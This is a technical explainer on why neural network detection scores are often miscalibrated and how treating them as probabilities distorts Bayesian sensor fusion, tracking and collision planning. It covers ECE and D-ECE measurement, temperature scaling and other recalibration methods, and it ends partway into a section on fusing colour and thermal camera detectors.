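# Overconfident neural network scores used as probabilities in sensor fusion and planning

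## What a network's score is, and what a filter or planner takes it to be

Robots and automated vehicles find the objects around them with neural networks, which turn a camera image or laser scan into a list of detections. A detection usually has a class ("pedestrian"), a box that marks its position, and a score between 0 and 1 that the network attaches to the class. Other software then uses these detections to merge evidence by Bayes' rule, follow objects over time with statistical filters, and plan a path by weighing the chance of a collision. These calculations need probabilities, and scores are often used as such. A score has the range of a probability, but the way a network computes it doesn't guarantee that it is one. A network is overconfident when its scores are higher than the frequency with which it is right, and this error carries over into the later calculations.

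Suppose a car's camera detector reports a pedestrian at the kerb with a score of 0.9. A fusion step combines this score with data from a radar or second camera on the same spot to produce one probability that somebody is there. A tracker links the detection to those from earlier frames and either keeps or drops the object. A common choice is the Kalman filter, which weights each measurement according to its assumed error. A planner then decides whether to brake, perhaps under a chance constraint, a rule that the computed probability of collision must stay below a fixed limit. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on 3D detectors for driving, also describes detected boxes as input for object tracking and collision avoidance. Any component that takes a network's output as input is a consumer of that output. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give a reason for passing on a score in *On Calibration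 of Modern Neural Networks*: when the detector is unsure about an obstacle, the car should rely more on its other sensors for braking. This works only if the network gives low scores when it is likely to be wrong.

### From logits to scores

The last layer of a classifying network produces one unbounded number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the list of logits z into positive numbers that sum to 1:

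score for class k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

If the logits are 4.0 for pedestrian, 1.5 for cyclist and 0.5 for background, their exponentials are 54.6, 4.5 and 1.6, and dividing each by their sum gives scores of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. Many detectors instead treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question and use the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which maps a logit of 2.2 to 0.90. The inverse of the sigmoid is log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of p. So if the score were a true probability, the logit would be the log-odds that Bayesian software adds up.

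Now double all three logits, to 8, 3 and 1. The order of the classes stays the same, and so does every decision about which class to pick, but the pedestrian score rises from 0.90 to 0.99. Accuracy therefore cannot tell the two networks apart. (Temperature scaling, the best-known repair, makes use of this freedom by dividing all logits by one fitted number.)

The training loss sets the scale of a network's scores. The usual choice is log loss, also called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood, which is the negative logarithm of the score the network gave to the true class. Suppose a pedestrian is present in 70% of images of a certain kind. Scoring all of them 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.61, while 0.9 gives 0.76 and 0.99 gives 1.39. The average loss is lowest at exactly 0.7. A loss whose expected value is lowest at the true probability is called proper, and this is why many people expect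 networks trained with log loss to give accurate probabilities.

The expectation holds for a search over all possible functions, with unlimited data. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of how it fails when the family of functions is limited. One class is spread evenly over the interval from −3 to 1 and the other over −1 to 3. Where the intervals overlap, both classes are equally likely, so the correct score is 0.5 throughout. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth rising curve, so even the curve that minimises a proper loss gives scores in the overlap that run from well below 0.5 to well above it.

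Deep networks can express far more than this, and their poor calibration comes mostly from the data. Guo and colleagues point out that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the loss further only by raising its scores. It makes almost no errors on the training images for the loss to penalize, but it does make errors on new images. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain why calibration has varied between generations of networks. Image classifiers that fitted small datasets perfectly had poor probabilities, while some newer networks trained on very large datasets have surprisingly good ones, because their loss on new data is nearly the same as their loss on training data. Overconfidence is therefore common but not universal, and only measurement can show whether a particular network is overconfident.

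Some detectors are trained with focal loss, which came into use with object detection and multiplies log loss by (1 − score)^γ so that easy examples count for less. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, prove that for any γ above 0 even the ideal minimiser of this loss does not give the true probability, and that its top score is too low whenever that score is above 0.5. With two classes and γ = 2, a common setting, a score of 0.7 corresponds to a true probability of about 0.91 by their equations. Networks trained this way can still look well calibrated in tests because this underconfidence offsets the overconfidence from overfitting, so a filter or planner that takes their scores as probabilities relies on the two errors cancelling.

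### Calibration and its measures

Scores are calibrated when they match frequencies. In symbols, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(correct | score = p) = p

If a network is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions with a score of 0.8 are right. That proportion depends on the inputs, so calibration is a property of the network and the data together, and a network that is calibrated in one city may not be calibrated in another. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors used outside their training domain, notes that calibration often fails there, and can fail even when a method has successfully aligned the network's internal features between the two domains.

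A finite test set has too few predictions with a score of exactly 0.8 to measure accuracy at that score, so predictions are usually sorted into bins of similar score. A reliability diagram plots the share of correct answers in each bin against the bin's mean score. The points lie on the diagonal if the network is calibrated and below it if the network is overconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between mean score and share correct, with each bin weighted by its share of all predictions. The following table shows the calculation for 1,000 invented classifications.

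| Score range | Predictions | Mean score | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.017 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 250 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.035 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 400 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.048 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.73 | | ECE ≈ 0.11 |

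The top bin has five times as many errors as its scores imply, even though an ECE of 0.11 sounds moderate. Its mean score of 0.97 implies 12 errors in 400 predictions, and the table shows 60. ECE measures differences in probability, but much of the damage in fusion and planning depends on ratios, and near 0 and 1 a small difference can be a very large ratio. ECE also misses errors that cancel within a bin, such as scores that are too high at night and too low by day.

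Two older measures don't use bins. One is log loss, computed on test data. The other is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Log loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily. A wrong answer with a score of 0.999 adds 6.9 to the log loss sum, but almost exactly 1 to the Brier sum. That severity may be welcome in a safety case, but Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, warns that a handful of wrongly labelled test images can dominate the log loss.

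Both measures mix calibration with something else, and the something else matters. If 2% of a detector's candidate boxes contain a pedestrian, a network that gives every box a score of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated and of no use to anyone. Lane describes how the Brier score separates the two properties:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the calibration error, here in squared form, and lower is better. Resolution measures how far the outcome frequency at each score is from the base rate, and uncertainty depends only on the data. On a dataset split evenly between two classes, a constant score of 0.5 has reliability and resolution of 0, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. A network that outputs 0.8 and 0.2 equally often, with the positive class occurring at those rates, also has a reliability of 0, but its resolution is 0.09 and its Brier score is 0.16.

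Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, go further and argue that calibration error should play no part in judging a system's probabilities. In their view, good probabilities are those that lead to decisions with low losses. Given a probability for each state of the world and a loss for each combination of state and action, the best action is the one with the lowest expected loss. A somewhat miscalibrated network that can tell pedestrians from lamp posts will lead to better decisions than a calibrated one that can't, and an engineer can always recalibrate the network with a correction fitted on held-out data.

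This seems right as advice on choosing a network, but it is less reassuring about a chain that already runs without that step, as the same decision rule shows. Suppose needless braking carries a loss of 1 and hitting a pedestrian a loss of 1,000. Braking then has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of a pedestrian in the path exceeds 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. If the planner receives 0.0005 when the true probability is 0.005, it drives on when it should brake. That gap of 0.0045 would barely change an ECE computed with bins 0.1 wide.

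### What counts as correct for a detector

A classifier's label is either right or wrong, but a detector also predicts a box, and no box fits perfectly, so testers need a rule for which detections count as correct. The usual rule accepts a detection if its class is right and its box overlaps a labelled box enough. Testers measure overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and often set the threshold at 0.5.

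In *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020) adapted expected calibration error (ECE) to object detectors. They replaced accuracy with precision, the share of detections that are correct, because a missed object has no detection and so no score. The resulting measure, detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), is the weighted average gap between score and precision across bins. Their full version bins detections by box position and size as well as score, because they found that the error grows towards the edges of the image, where pedestrians step into the road. Many later papers bin by score alone.

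The measured error depends heavily on the rule for counting a hit. Küppers and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on the COCO collection of everyday photographs. For the same detections and scores, they measured a D-ECE of 19.2% with an IoU threshold of 0.6 and 32.5% with a threshold of 0.75. Recalibration brought the error below 1% in both cases but used a different correction for each threshold, so one box can have two calibrated scores, one for each definition of a hit. *From Black-box to White-box* (2021) adds another choice. Detectors first produce many overlapping boxes per object and then discard the duplicates, and a tester may define calibration for the boxes before or after this step.

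The 0.5 IoU threshold becomes doubtful for distant pedestrians. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) studied people in infrared images taken from drones. An error of 2 pixels sideways and 1 pixel vertically leaves an IoU of 0.87 on a box of 32 × 96 pixels, but only 0.30 on a box of 4 × 12. Among the matched detections that failed the 0.5 threshold with no other labelled person nearby, 83.8% passed under a measure based on the distance between boxes. Most of those boxes are roughly on a person, but D-ECE counts them as false alarms, so a network trained to reduce D-ECE will lower its scores for people who are really there.

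Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, object that D-ECE ignores how well an accepted box fits and changes with the minimum score testers require to keep a detection. In their comparison of five detectors, the one that ranks worst with a minimum of 0.3 has the best D-ECE with a minimum of 0.7. They favour measures that compare the score with the overlap itself. Whether such measures are suitable depends on how the score is used. A tracker needs an estimate of how far off the box is, and a score that reflects overlap provides some information about this. A fusion step that determines whether a person is present needs the probability of presence, and neither kind of measure tests for exactly that. Neither kind counts the objects that the detector missed.

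### Bayes' rule and the three assumptions

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The University of Dundee's *3.11 Bayes’ rule* gives it in this form:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior and posterior odds describe the state of knowledge before and after the measurement. The likelihood ratio is the probability of this measurement if a pedestrian is there, divided by its probability if nobody is. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and each new piece of evidence adds a term. A filter or planner that uses network scores in this sum makes three assumptions about them, any one of which can fail while the other two hold.

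The first is that the scores are calibrated. In the top bin of the table, the score is 0.97 but the true figure is 0.85. If two sensors each return 0.97, with even prior odds and independent errors, the consumer multiplies odds of 32.3 by 32.3 and calculates a chance of about 1 in 1,000 that the spot is empty. The correct odds are 5.67 × 5.67, which give a chance of about 1 in 33. An error of 0.12 in each score therefore makes the consumer underestimate the probability of a false alarm by a factor of about 30.

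The second assumption concerns the kind of probability. A calibrated score is a posterior, the probability of a pedestrian given the image, and it already includes the base rate of the data. To apply Bayes' rule, the filter or planner needs a likelihood ratio, which it can get by dividing the odds of the score by the prior odds, or in logarithms by subtracting the prior's log-odds. The literature on occupancy grids, maps that store for each cell of space the probability that something fills it, uses both kinds of input. *OHM* (2022) adds the logarithm of a likelihood ratio for each sensor reading. *Learning to Represent Surroundings, Anticipate Motion and Take Informed Actions* (2024) starts from a posterior for each reading, adds its log-odds and subtracts those of the prior. *Confidence-rich grid mapping* (2020) calls such a single-reading posterior an inverse sensor model. Both updates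 are correct when given the kind of input they were designed for.

Leaving out the subtraction can make the combined probability unexpectedly low. Suppose pedestrians occupy 10% of candidate spots, and two sensors with independent errors each give a calibrated 0.3. Each sensor has tripled the probability, and the full formula combines them to give 0.62. Plain multiplication of the odds gives 0.16, which is lower than either sensor's estimate. With a prior of 0.5, the term to subtract is zero and the mistake has no effect, so it can go unnoticed in a program tested on balanced data. The relevant prior may also differ from the proportion of pedestrians on the street. A network trained on data in which half the candidates were pedestrians has that 50% prior built into its scores. If only 10% of candidates on the street are pedestrians, and pedestrians look the same as in training, a score of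 0.9 corresponds to a probability of 0.5.

The third assumption is conditional independence, meaning that once the true state is known, one measurement gives no information about the errors of another. Without it, one cannot simply multiply the likelihood ratios. *Multimodal sensor data fusion for in-situ classification of animal behavior* (2022), which merges the outputs of a motion-sensor classifier and a satellite-positioning classifier, states the assumption and adopts it to keep the calculation tractable. The assumption may be a fair approximation for two sensors that work on different physical principles. *Fusion framework and multimodality for the Laplacian approximation of Bayesian neural networks* (2023) names the two cases that make up most practical use: several classifiers on one input, and one classifier on many images, for example from a video stream. Shared errors are easy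 to imagine in both cases, since a poster of a person, for instance, looks like a person in every frame.

If a filter starts from an even prior and treats ten frames scored 0.7 each as independent, it computes odds of about 4,800 to 1, a probability of 0.9998. If the frames are nearly identical, they provide only as much evidence as one frame, and the probability is still 0.7. Recalibrating the network would not help, because 0.7 was the right score for each frame. Frames in real video are partly dependent, and testing them one at a time does not measure how dependent they are.

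## Image classifiers: the evidence of overconfidence and the repair by temperature scaling

Researchers have measured calibration more than the other two assumptions, mainly on image classifiers, which assign one class to a whole picture and predict no box. Most of the measures and repairs that later work applies to detectors come from this simpler setting.

### The measurements of 2017

In 2005 Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana reported that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Twelve years later, Guo and colleagues found that this no longer held. On CIFAR-100, a collection of very small photographs in 100 classes, they compared the five-layer LeNet design from the 1990s with a 110-layer version of the 2016 ResNet design. LeNet got 45% of the test images wrong and had an ECE of 4.9%. The ResNet got only 28% wrong, but its ECE was 16.5%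 because its average score was far above its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a similar collection with 10 classes, the ECEs were much closer, at 3.0% for LeNet and 4.6% for the ResNet, so the gap between the two networks depends a good deal on the task.

The full study covered six image datasets and several text datasets. The image datasets ranged from house numbers to ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. For each dataset, the researchers held back some labelled data to fit corrections (5,000 images for CIFAR, 25,000 for ImageNet) and measured ECE with 15 bins on a separate test set. Most networks had an ECE between 4% and 10%. The table gives some of the results, and its last three columns show the ECE after different kinds of recalibration.

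| Images | Network and layers | Test error | ECE, raw | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 | 44.9% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 | 27.8% | 16.5% | 2.7% | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet, 40 | 26.5% | 10.4% | 2.7% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 | 6.2% | 4.6% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
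| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 | 22.3% | 5.5% | 4.4% | 4.8% | 1.9% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet, 161 | 22.6% | 6.3% | 4.5% | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| Bird species | ResNet, 50 | 22.5% | 9.2% | 4.3% | 5.2% | 1.9% |
| House numbers | ResNet, 152 | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Before any correction, the house-number network has a very small ECE, but it also makes very few errors. Its ECE is about a fifth of its error rate, and the ImageNet ResNet's is about a quarter. If the whole gap is overconfidence, both networks' scores imply error rates that are too low by a similar factor. That factor would affect the result of any fusion step that multiplies odds, even when the ECE is small.

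To see what had changed since the 1990s, Guo and colleagues varied one property of a network at a time. On CIFAR-100, ECE grew substantially as they added layers to a ResNet with 64 filters per layer, and again as they added filters to a ResNet with 14 layers. Batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside a network during training, made a six-layer network worse calibrated but slightly more accurate. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved calibration. The calibration of the 110-layer ResNet kept improving as they increased the penalty well past the point where accuracy was best. Designers, however, had been reducing weight decay, and the best ImageNet networks of 2015 used a tenth as much as earlier ones. The researchers say they cannot claim that any of these links is causal.

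### Why training inflates the scores

Depth, width and weak weight decay all make it easier for a network to fit nearly all its training images. Once it does, it can lower its log loss only by raising its scores. If an image has logits of 4, 1 and 0 for three classes and the first class is the true one, the log loss is 0.07. Doubling the logits to 8, 2 and 0 lowers it to 0.003.

Suppose the network gives the same logits to many new images, of which 72% belong to the first class and 28% to the second. An image from the second class has a loss of 3.1 with the original logits and 6.0 with the doubled ones. Doubling the logits therefore raises the average loss on new images from 0.91 to 1.68, while halving the original logits lowers it to 0.73. Accuracy is 72% in all three cases.

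Guo and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. After 250 passes through the data, they cut the learning rate to a tenth, and both the log loss and the error rate on test images dropped at once. The test log loss then rose again while the test error continued to fall, from 29% to 27%, which shows that the network was overfitting in its probabilities but not in its choice of class.

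Stopping training at the lowest log loss gives better probabilities but a worse classifier. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) recommends choosing the stopping point by how well the scores separate the classes, then correcting the calibration. The advice makes sense because the scale of the scores is much easier to correct later than their separation.

Overfitting may not fully explain overconfidence. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) cites theoretical work on logistic regression with very many inputs, in which calibration does not simply get worse as the number of parameters grows. The paper concludes that overconfidence in oversized models has a more complex source than classical overfitting.

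### Methods of recalibration

Recalibration adjusts a trained network's scores without changing the network itself. An engineer runs the network on held-out images with known classes, fits a function that maps raw scores to better-calibrated ones, and applies that function to every later output.

Histogram binning is the simplest method. It sorts the held-out predictions into bins by score and replaces every score in a bin with the share of correct answers there. In the invented example from the previous section, 85% of the predictions scored between 0.9 and 1.0 were correct, so 0.91 and 0.999 would both become 0.85. The average score in the bin then matches its accuracy, but the method discards any difference between the two predictions.

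Isotonic regression chooses the bin boundaries from the data while ensuring that the corrected score never falls as the raw score rises. The algorithm sorts the held-out predictions by score. Wherever a higher-scored group is correct less often than the group below it, the algorithm merges the two and gives both their common average. The result is the non-decreasing step function that fits the outcomes with the least squared error. If every prediction in the top group is correct, that group's corrected score is exactly 1. This is a problem for fusion because the log-odds of 1 are infinite, so no amount of later evidence can change a Bayesian filter's conclusion.

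Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999 for an older kind of classifier, fits a smooth curve instead. For a two-class network with logit z, the corrected score is

q = sigmoid(a·z + b)

where a and b are the values that give the lowest log loss on the held-out images. The factor a stretches or shrinks the logits, and b shifts them all by the same amount. The shift can repair a wrong base rate. In the earlier example, where the share of pedestrians fell from 50% in training to 10% on the street, a shift of −2.2 makes the correction.

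There are several ways to extend Platt's formula to more than two classes. Vector scaling gives each class its own factor and shift, so it has 200 parameters for CIFAR-100. Matrix scaling also lets each corrected logit depend on all the raw ones, so it has 10,100. When Guo and colleagues fitted those 10,100 parameters to 5,000 held-out images, the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet rose from 16.5% to 25.5%. On ImageNet, where matrix scaling has about a million parameters, the fit did not converge.

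Temperature scaling goes to the other extreme and uses a single number for all classes. It divides every logit by a temperature T before the softmax:

score for class k = exp(z_k/T) / (exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_K/T))

A temperature of 1 leaves the logits 4, 1 and 0 unchanged and gives scores of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. A temperature of 2 turns the logits into 2, 0.5 and 0 and gives scores of 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does too. In the example above, the first class was right for 72% of the images, so the best temperature is close to 2.

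With two classes, a temperature of 2 halves the log-odds of every score, so 0.99 becomes 0.91 and 0.90 becomes 0.75. Each detection then adds half as much to the sum of evidence in Bayesian software.

Fitting T takes a fraction of a second. Mattei and Loureiro show that the log loss on the held-out set, as a function of 1/T, has a single lowest point as long as the network gets at least one held-out image wrong. If it gets none wrong, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the correction pushes every top score towards 1. This can happen with a small held-out set. For example, a network with 99% accuracy has a 13% chance of making no error on 200 images. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, which ensures that recalibration never makes a network more confident. They also note that the method works for a detector that exports only scores and not logits, because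 raising each score to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the same answer.

According to Mattei and Loureiro, the statistician David Cox used the one-parameter correction now called temperature scaling in 1958, to test whether probability forecasts were calibrated.

### What one temperature cannot repair

Temperature scaling beat the other methods on most of the image tasks, although Guo and colleagues had expected the more flexible methods to do better. The factors they fitted for vector scaling were nearly equal, so it had almost the same effect as a single temperature. They concluded that the miscalibration of these networks was mostly one error of scale.

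Temperature scaling cannot correct errors that differ between images with the same score. Suppose a two-class network gives a score of 0.9 to equal numbers of daytime and night images, and is right on 95% of the daytime images and 70% of the night images. The fitted temperature is about 1.4, which changes every score to 0.825. This matches the average accuracy, so the ECE is zero, but the scores are 0.125 too low for the daytime images and 0.125 too high for the night images. Any method that uses only the score has this limit, including histogram binning and isotonic regression. Temperature scaling also lacks the shift used in Platt scaling. With two classes, it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged at any temperature, so it cannot correct a wrong base rate.

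A low ECE also does not guarantee good calibration in every range of scores. For the 40-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 10.4% to 1.2%, but the gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst of the 15 bins fell only from 21.5% to 19.4%. Guo and colleagues warn that this worst-bin figure is very sensitive to the choice of bins, and a bin with few images can show a large gap by chance.

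Temperature scaling preserves the ranking of classes within an image, but not always the ranking of images by their top scores. For example, a ten-class classifier might give one image a top score of 0.88, with the other 0.12 on a single class, and a second image a top score of 0.90, with the other 0.10 split equally among the remaining nine classes. At a temperature of 2, the first top score falls to 0.73 and the second to 0.50, which reverses their order. A system that keeps only predictions above a threshold may therefore keep different ones after recalibration, so its threshold needs to be set again.

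Flexible methods have done better in newer comparisons, provided they are constrained. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) tested dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments, of which 41 used image networks. On 20 multiclass image tasks, the best method was a form of matrix scaling with penalties that depend on the number of classes and held-out images. It beat close to 95% of its competitors on average, while leaving the scores uncorrected beat fewer than 20%. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025), which introduced this method, also confirms the older result that matrix scaling without such penalties overfits badly on CIFAR-100.

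On ImageNet, where the full matrix is too large to fit, a method closely related to temperature scaling performed best in tests by Berta and colleagues. It averages the raw scores, the temperature-scaled scores and an equal score for every class, using fitted weights. Plain temperature scaling was also among the best. It is a sensible default for a classifier with little held-out data, but with more data, vector scaling or the penalised matrix is now worth trying.

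### Newer networks

The networks of 2017 were mostly convolutional, which means they slide small filters over the image, and most learned only from the target dataset. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues measured the calibration of 180 models from 16 families, including many that had first trained on far larger collections. Two non-convolutional designs were the best calibrated and were also highly accurate: the vision transformer, which treats an image as a sequence of patches, and the MLP-Mixer.

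Within a family, larger models still tended to be slightly worse calibrated on ordinary ImageNet images. The larger of two vision transformers had an ECE of 1.7%, against 1.0% for the smaller, but its error rate was lower, at 11.8% against 19.4%. The amount of training data had little effect on calibration. For one ResNet, increasing the initial training set from 1.3 million to 300 million images left the ECE after temperature scaling at about 1.8%. Minderer and colleagues speculate that architecture matters most.

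Most of the models Minderer and colleagues tested were still slightly overconfident on ImageNet. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was clearly underconfident, and it was also the only family in the study trained with label smoothing. This technique lowers the training target for the true class slightly below 1 and spreads the difference over the other classes, so the training loss no longer keeps falling as the logits grow. Minderer and colleagues trained another EfficientNet with different amounts of smoothing. The smoothed versions had the lowest ECE before recalibration, but the version without smoothing was best after temperature scaling, on both clean and corrupted images. Smoothing had acted like a temperature that was not fitted to data, and they advise training without it and recalibrating afterwards.

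Underconfidence has since become common among strong ImageNet classifiers. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of test images correctly, but its scores were too low, giving an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4%. A vision transformer classified 81.8% correctly and had an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for the vision transformer. Raising ConvNeXt's scores requires a temperature below 1, so the rule that forbids such temperatures would have prevented this correction.

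Hekler and colleagues did not separate the possible causes, which include architecture, initial training on large datasets, data augmentation and regularisation. The label-smoothing experiment and a recent result on augmentation both make the training recipe a plausible cause. CutMix pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels. *OA-CutMix* (2026) corrects the mixed labels so that they match the visible content better, and the average ECE of one architecture fell from 8.75% to 3.27%.

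Which architectures are better calibrated also depends on the data. When Hekler and colleagues adapted four of the architectures to medical images, the convolutional ones were better calibrated than the transformers on all four datasets, the reverse of what Minderer and colleagues had found on ImageNet. Recalibration helped less on three of these datasets than it had on ImageNet. A robot's perception network is probably closer to these cases than to the ImageNet tests, since engineers often adapt a general network to their own smaller datasets.

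Adapting a vision-language model, which learns from images paired with text, can make its calibration worse. CLIP, one of the best known of these models, can classify images into classes that a user names. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP had an average ECE of 4.4% across 11 datasets before adaptation. After a common method of tuning its text input, the ECE was 12.5% on classes not used in the tuning. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) examines methods that adjust CLIP while it is in use. These methods generally raised its accuracy, but on one of the two groups of test sets their average ECE was between 7% and 28%, depending on the method, compared with about 5% for unadjusted CLIP.

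Some systems ask a vision-language model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage, and the stated confidence is usually too high. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025), most of the models without specific training in visual reasoning had an ECE above 25% in most tests, and models with that training did better. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models state nearly 100% confidence in objects that are not in the picture. Stated confidence is generated text, so there is even less reason for a planner to treat it as a probability than to treat a softmax score as one.

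Overconfidence is therefore no longer a general property of modern neural networks. The convolutional classifiers of the 2010s that were trained on one dataset until they fitted it almost perfectly are overconfident, and most confidence that models state in words is too high. Strong recent ImageNet classifiers are often underconfident. For networks adapted to a new task, the direction and size of the error in confidence are hard to predict without measuring them.

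Hekler and colleagues suggest that underconfidence may be an advantage in medicine, where caution is welcome. The argument carries over poorly to driving, where underconfidence can be unsafe too. If a network gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.80 when the true figure is 0.95, the planner underestimates the risk and may brake later. If it gives empty road 0.80 instead of 0.95, the car may brake unnecessarily.

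### How far ECE can be trusted

Nearly all these comparisons rest on ECE, which depends on the number of bins and test images as well as on the network. Minderer and colleagues describe how wide bins make the estimate too low, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within them. They also describe how having few images per bin makes it too high, because chance differences between score and accuracy count as calibration error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated network gives scores close to 0.8 on 1,000 test images. Chance alone produces an ECE of about 10% with 100 bins of 10 images each, and about 4% with 15 bins.

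This second bias is smaller for more accurate networks, so it can distort comparisons too. Minderer and colleagues compared ResNets of different sizes and training histories and found that whether the more accurate ones had higher or lower ECE after temperature scaling depended only on the number of bins. Differences of a percentage point between papers mean little unless the bins and sample sizes match. Large effects are more reliable. For example, the ECE of 16.5% that Guo and colleagues measured on 10,000 images with 15 bins is far larger than chance could produce.

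Rare classes have little effect on the average ECE. If 1% of test images show wheelchair users, and the network scores them 0.9 but gets only half of them right, they can add at most 0.4 percentage points. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) gives a real example from a vision-language model that answered yes-or-no questions about a dialogue. Its ECE was 17% overall, but 6% where the true answer was yes and 48% where it was no. Splitting by the true answer exaggerates the contrast, since even a calibrated model looks overconfident on the cases it gets wrong. The split still shows where the confident errors are, which is useful because the rare answer may be the one that matters for a vehicle.

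The usual ECE also checks only the class with the highest score. If a network gives 0.74 to a lamp post and 0.16 to a pedestrian, ECE measures whether such predictions are correct 74% of the time. It doesn't check the 0.16, which a cautious planner needs. Berta and colleagues use the term "full calibration" for the stricter requirement that the whole list of scores match the frequencies of the classes. A component that merges complete lists from two sensors depends on full calibration.

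*Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) tested a vision-language model whose stated confidence behaved much like the constant score in the previous section, which was calibrated but useless. In a condition where 90% of the model's answers were right, its stated confidence was nearly constant at about 0.9. The ECE was 1.1%, but the AUROC, the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, was 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. The model's internal score had a worse ECE, 5.3%, but an AUROC of 0.95. A fusion step would do far better with the internal score after recalibration.

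Berta and colleagues propose to judge recalibration by a proper score instead, such as the Brier score or log loss. These scores also reflect how well a network separates classes, but a correction that uses only the network's output can only preserve or damage that separation, because it adds no information about the image. If the score falls after recalibration, the cause must therefore be better calibration. Any useful distinctions the correction destroys raise the score. The measure is the average loss before recalibration minus the average loss after it, on the same test images, and it needs no bins.

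A correction can improve ECE while worsening log loss or the Brier score. In the 2017 tests, histogram binning lowered the ECE of the ImageNet DenseNet from 6.3% to 4.5% but raised its log loss from 0.93 to 1.47. Because the method corrected each class separately, it often changed the predicted class, and the error rate rose from 23% to 48%. Temperature scaling lowered the log loss from 0.93 to 0.89. In *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026), isotonic regression reduced the ECE of all nine networks on both sets of eye images, but slightly worsened the Brier score of one of them, from 0.180 to 0.190. Across the *CalArena* experiments, methods based on bins ranked well by ECE and poorly by Brier score.

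The main findings also hold under other measures. Temperature scaling cut the log loss of the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 1.50 to 1.04 without changing any predicted class. Minderer et al. and Hekler et al. both report that their results hold under log loss and the Brier score.

Of the two proper scores, Berta and colleagues prefer the Brier score to the log loss, because a single wrong answer given a probability of exactly 1 makes the log loss infinite. This is reasonable for ranking methods across many datasets. But for a robot that adds up log-odds, the infinite loss corresponds to a real failure, because a filter that has received a probability of 1 cannot recover from it. An engineer who recalibrates scores for such a filter has good reason to check the log loss as well and to set upper and lower limits on the scores.

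## Colour and thermal cameras: combining two detectors' scores by Bayes' rule

A vehicle that drives by day and night can carry a colour (RGB) camera and a thermal camera, which records heat. Each camera has its own detector, and software must combine the two detectors' scores for the same person into one. *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2021) presents ProbEn, a method that does this with Bayes' rule. ProbEn needs no training of its own, but its formula is correct only if both detectors' scores are true probabilities.

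### The fusion rule

ProbEn treats boxes from the two cameras as one object if they overlap enough, for example with an IoU above 0.5. Let y be the class of the object and x₁ and x₂ the two images. Bayes' rule gives

p(y | x₁, x₂) ∝ p(x₁, x₂ | y) × p(y)

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be rescaled so that the classes sum to 1. Under conditional independence, the first factor splits into p(x₁ | y) × p(x₂ | y). Each of these likelihoods is proportional to the network's posterior divided by the prior, p(y | x₁) / p(y) for the first camera, which leaves

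p(y | x₁, x₂) ∝ p(y | x₁) × p(y | x₂) / p(y)

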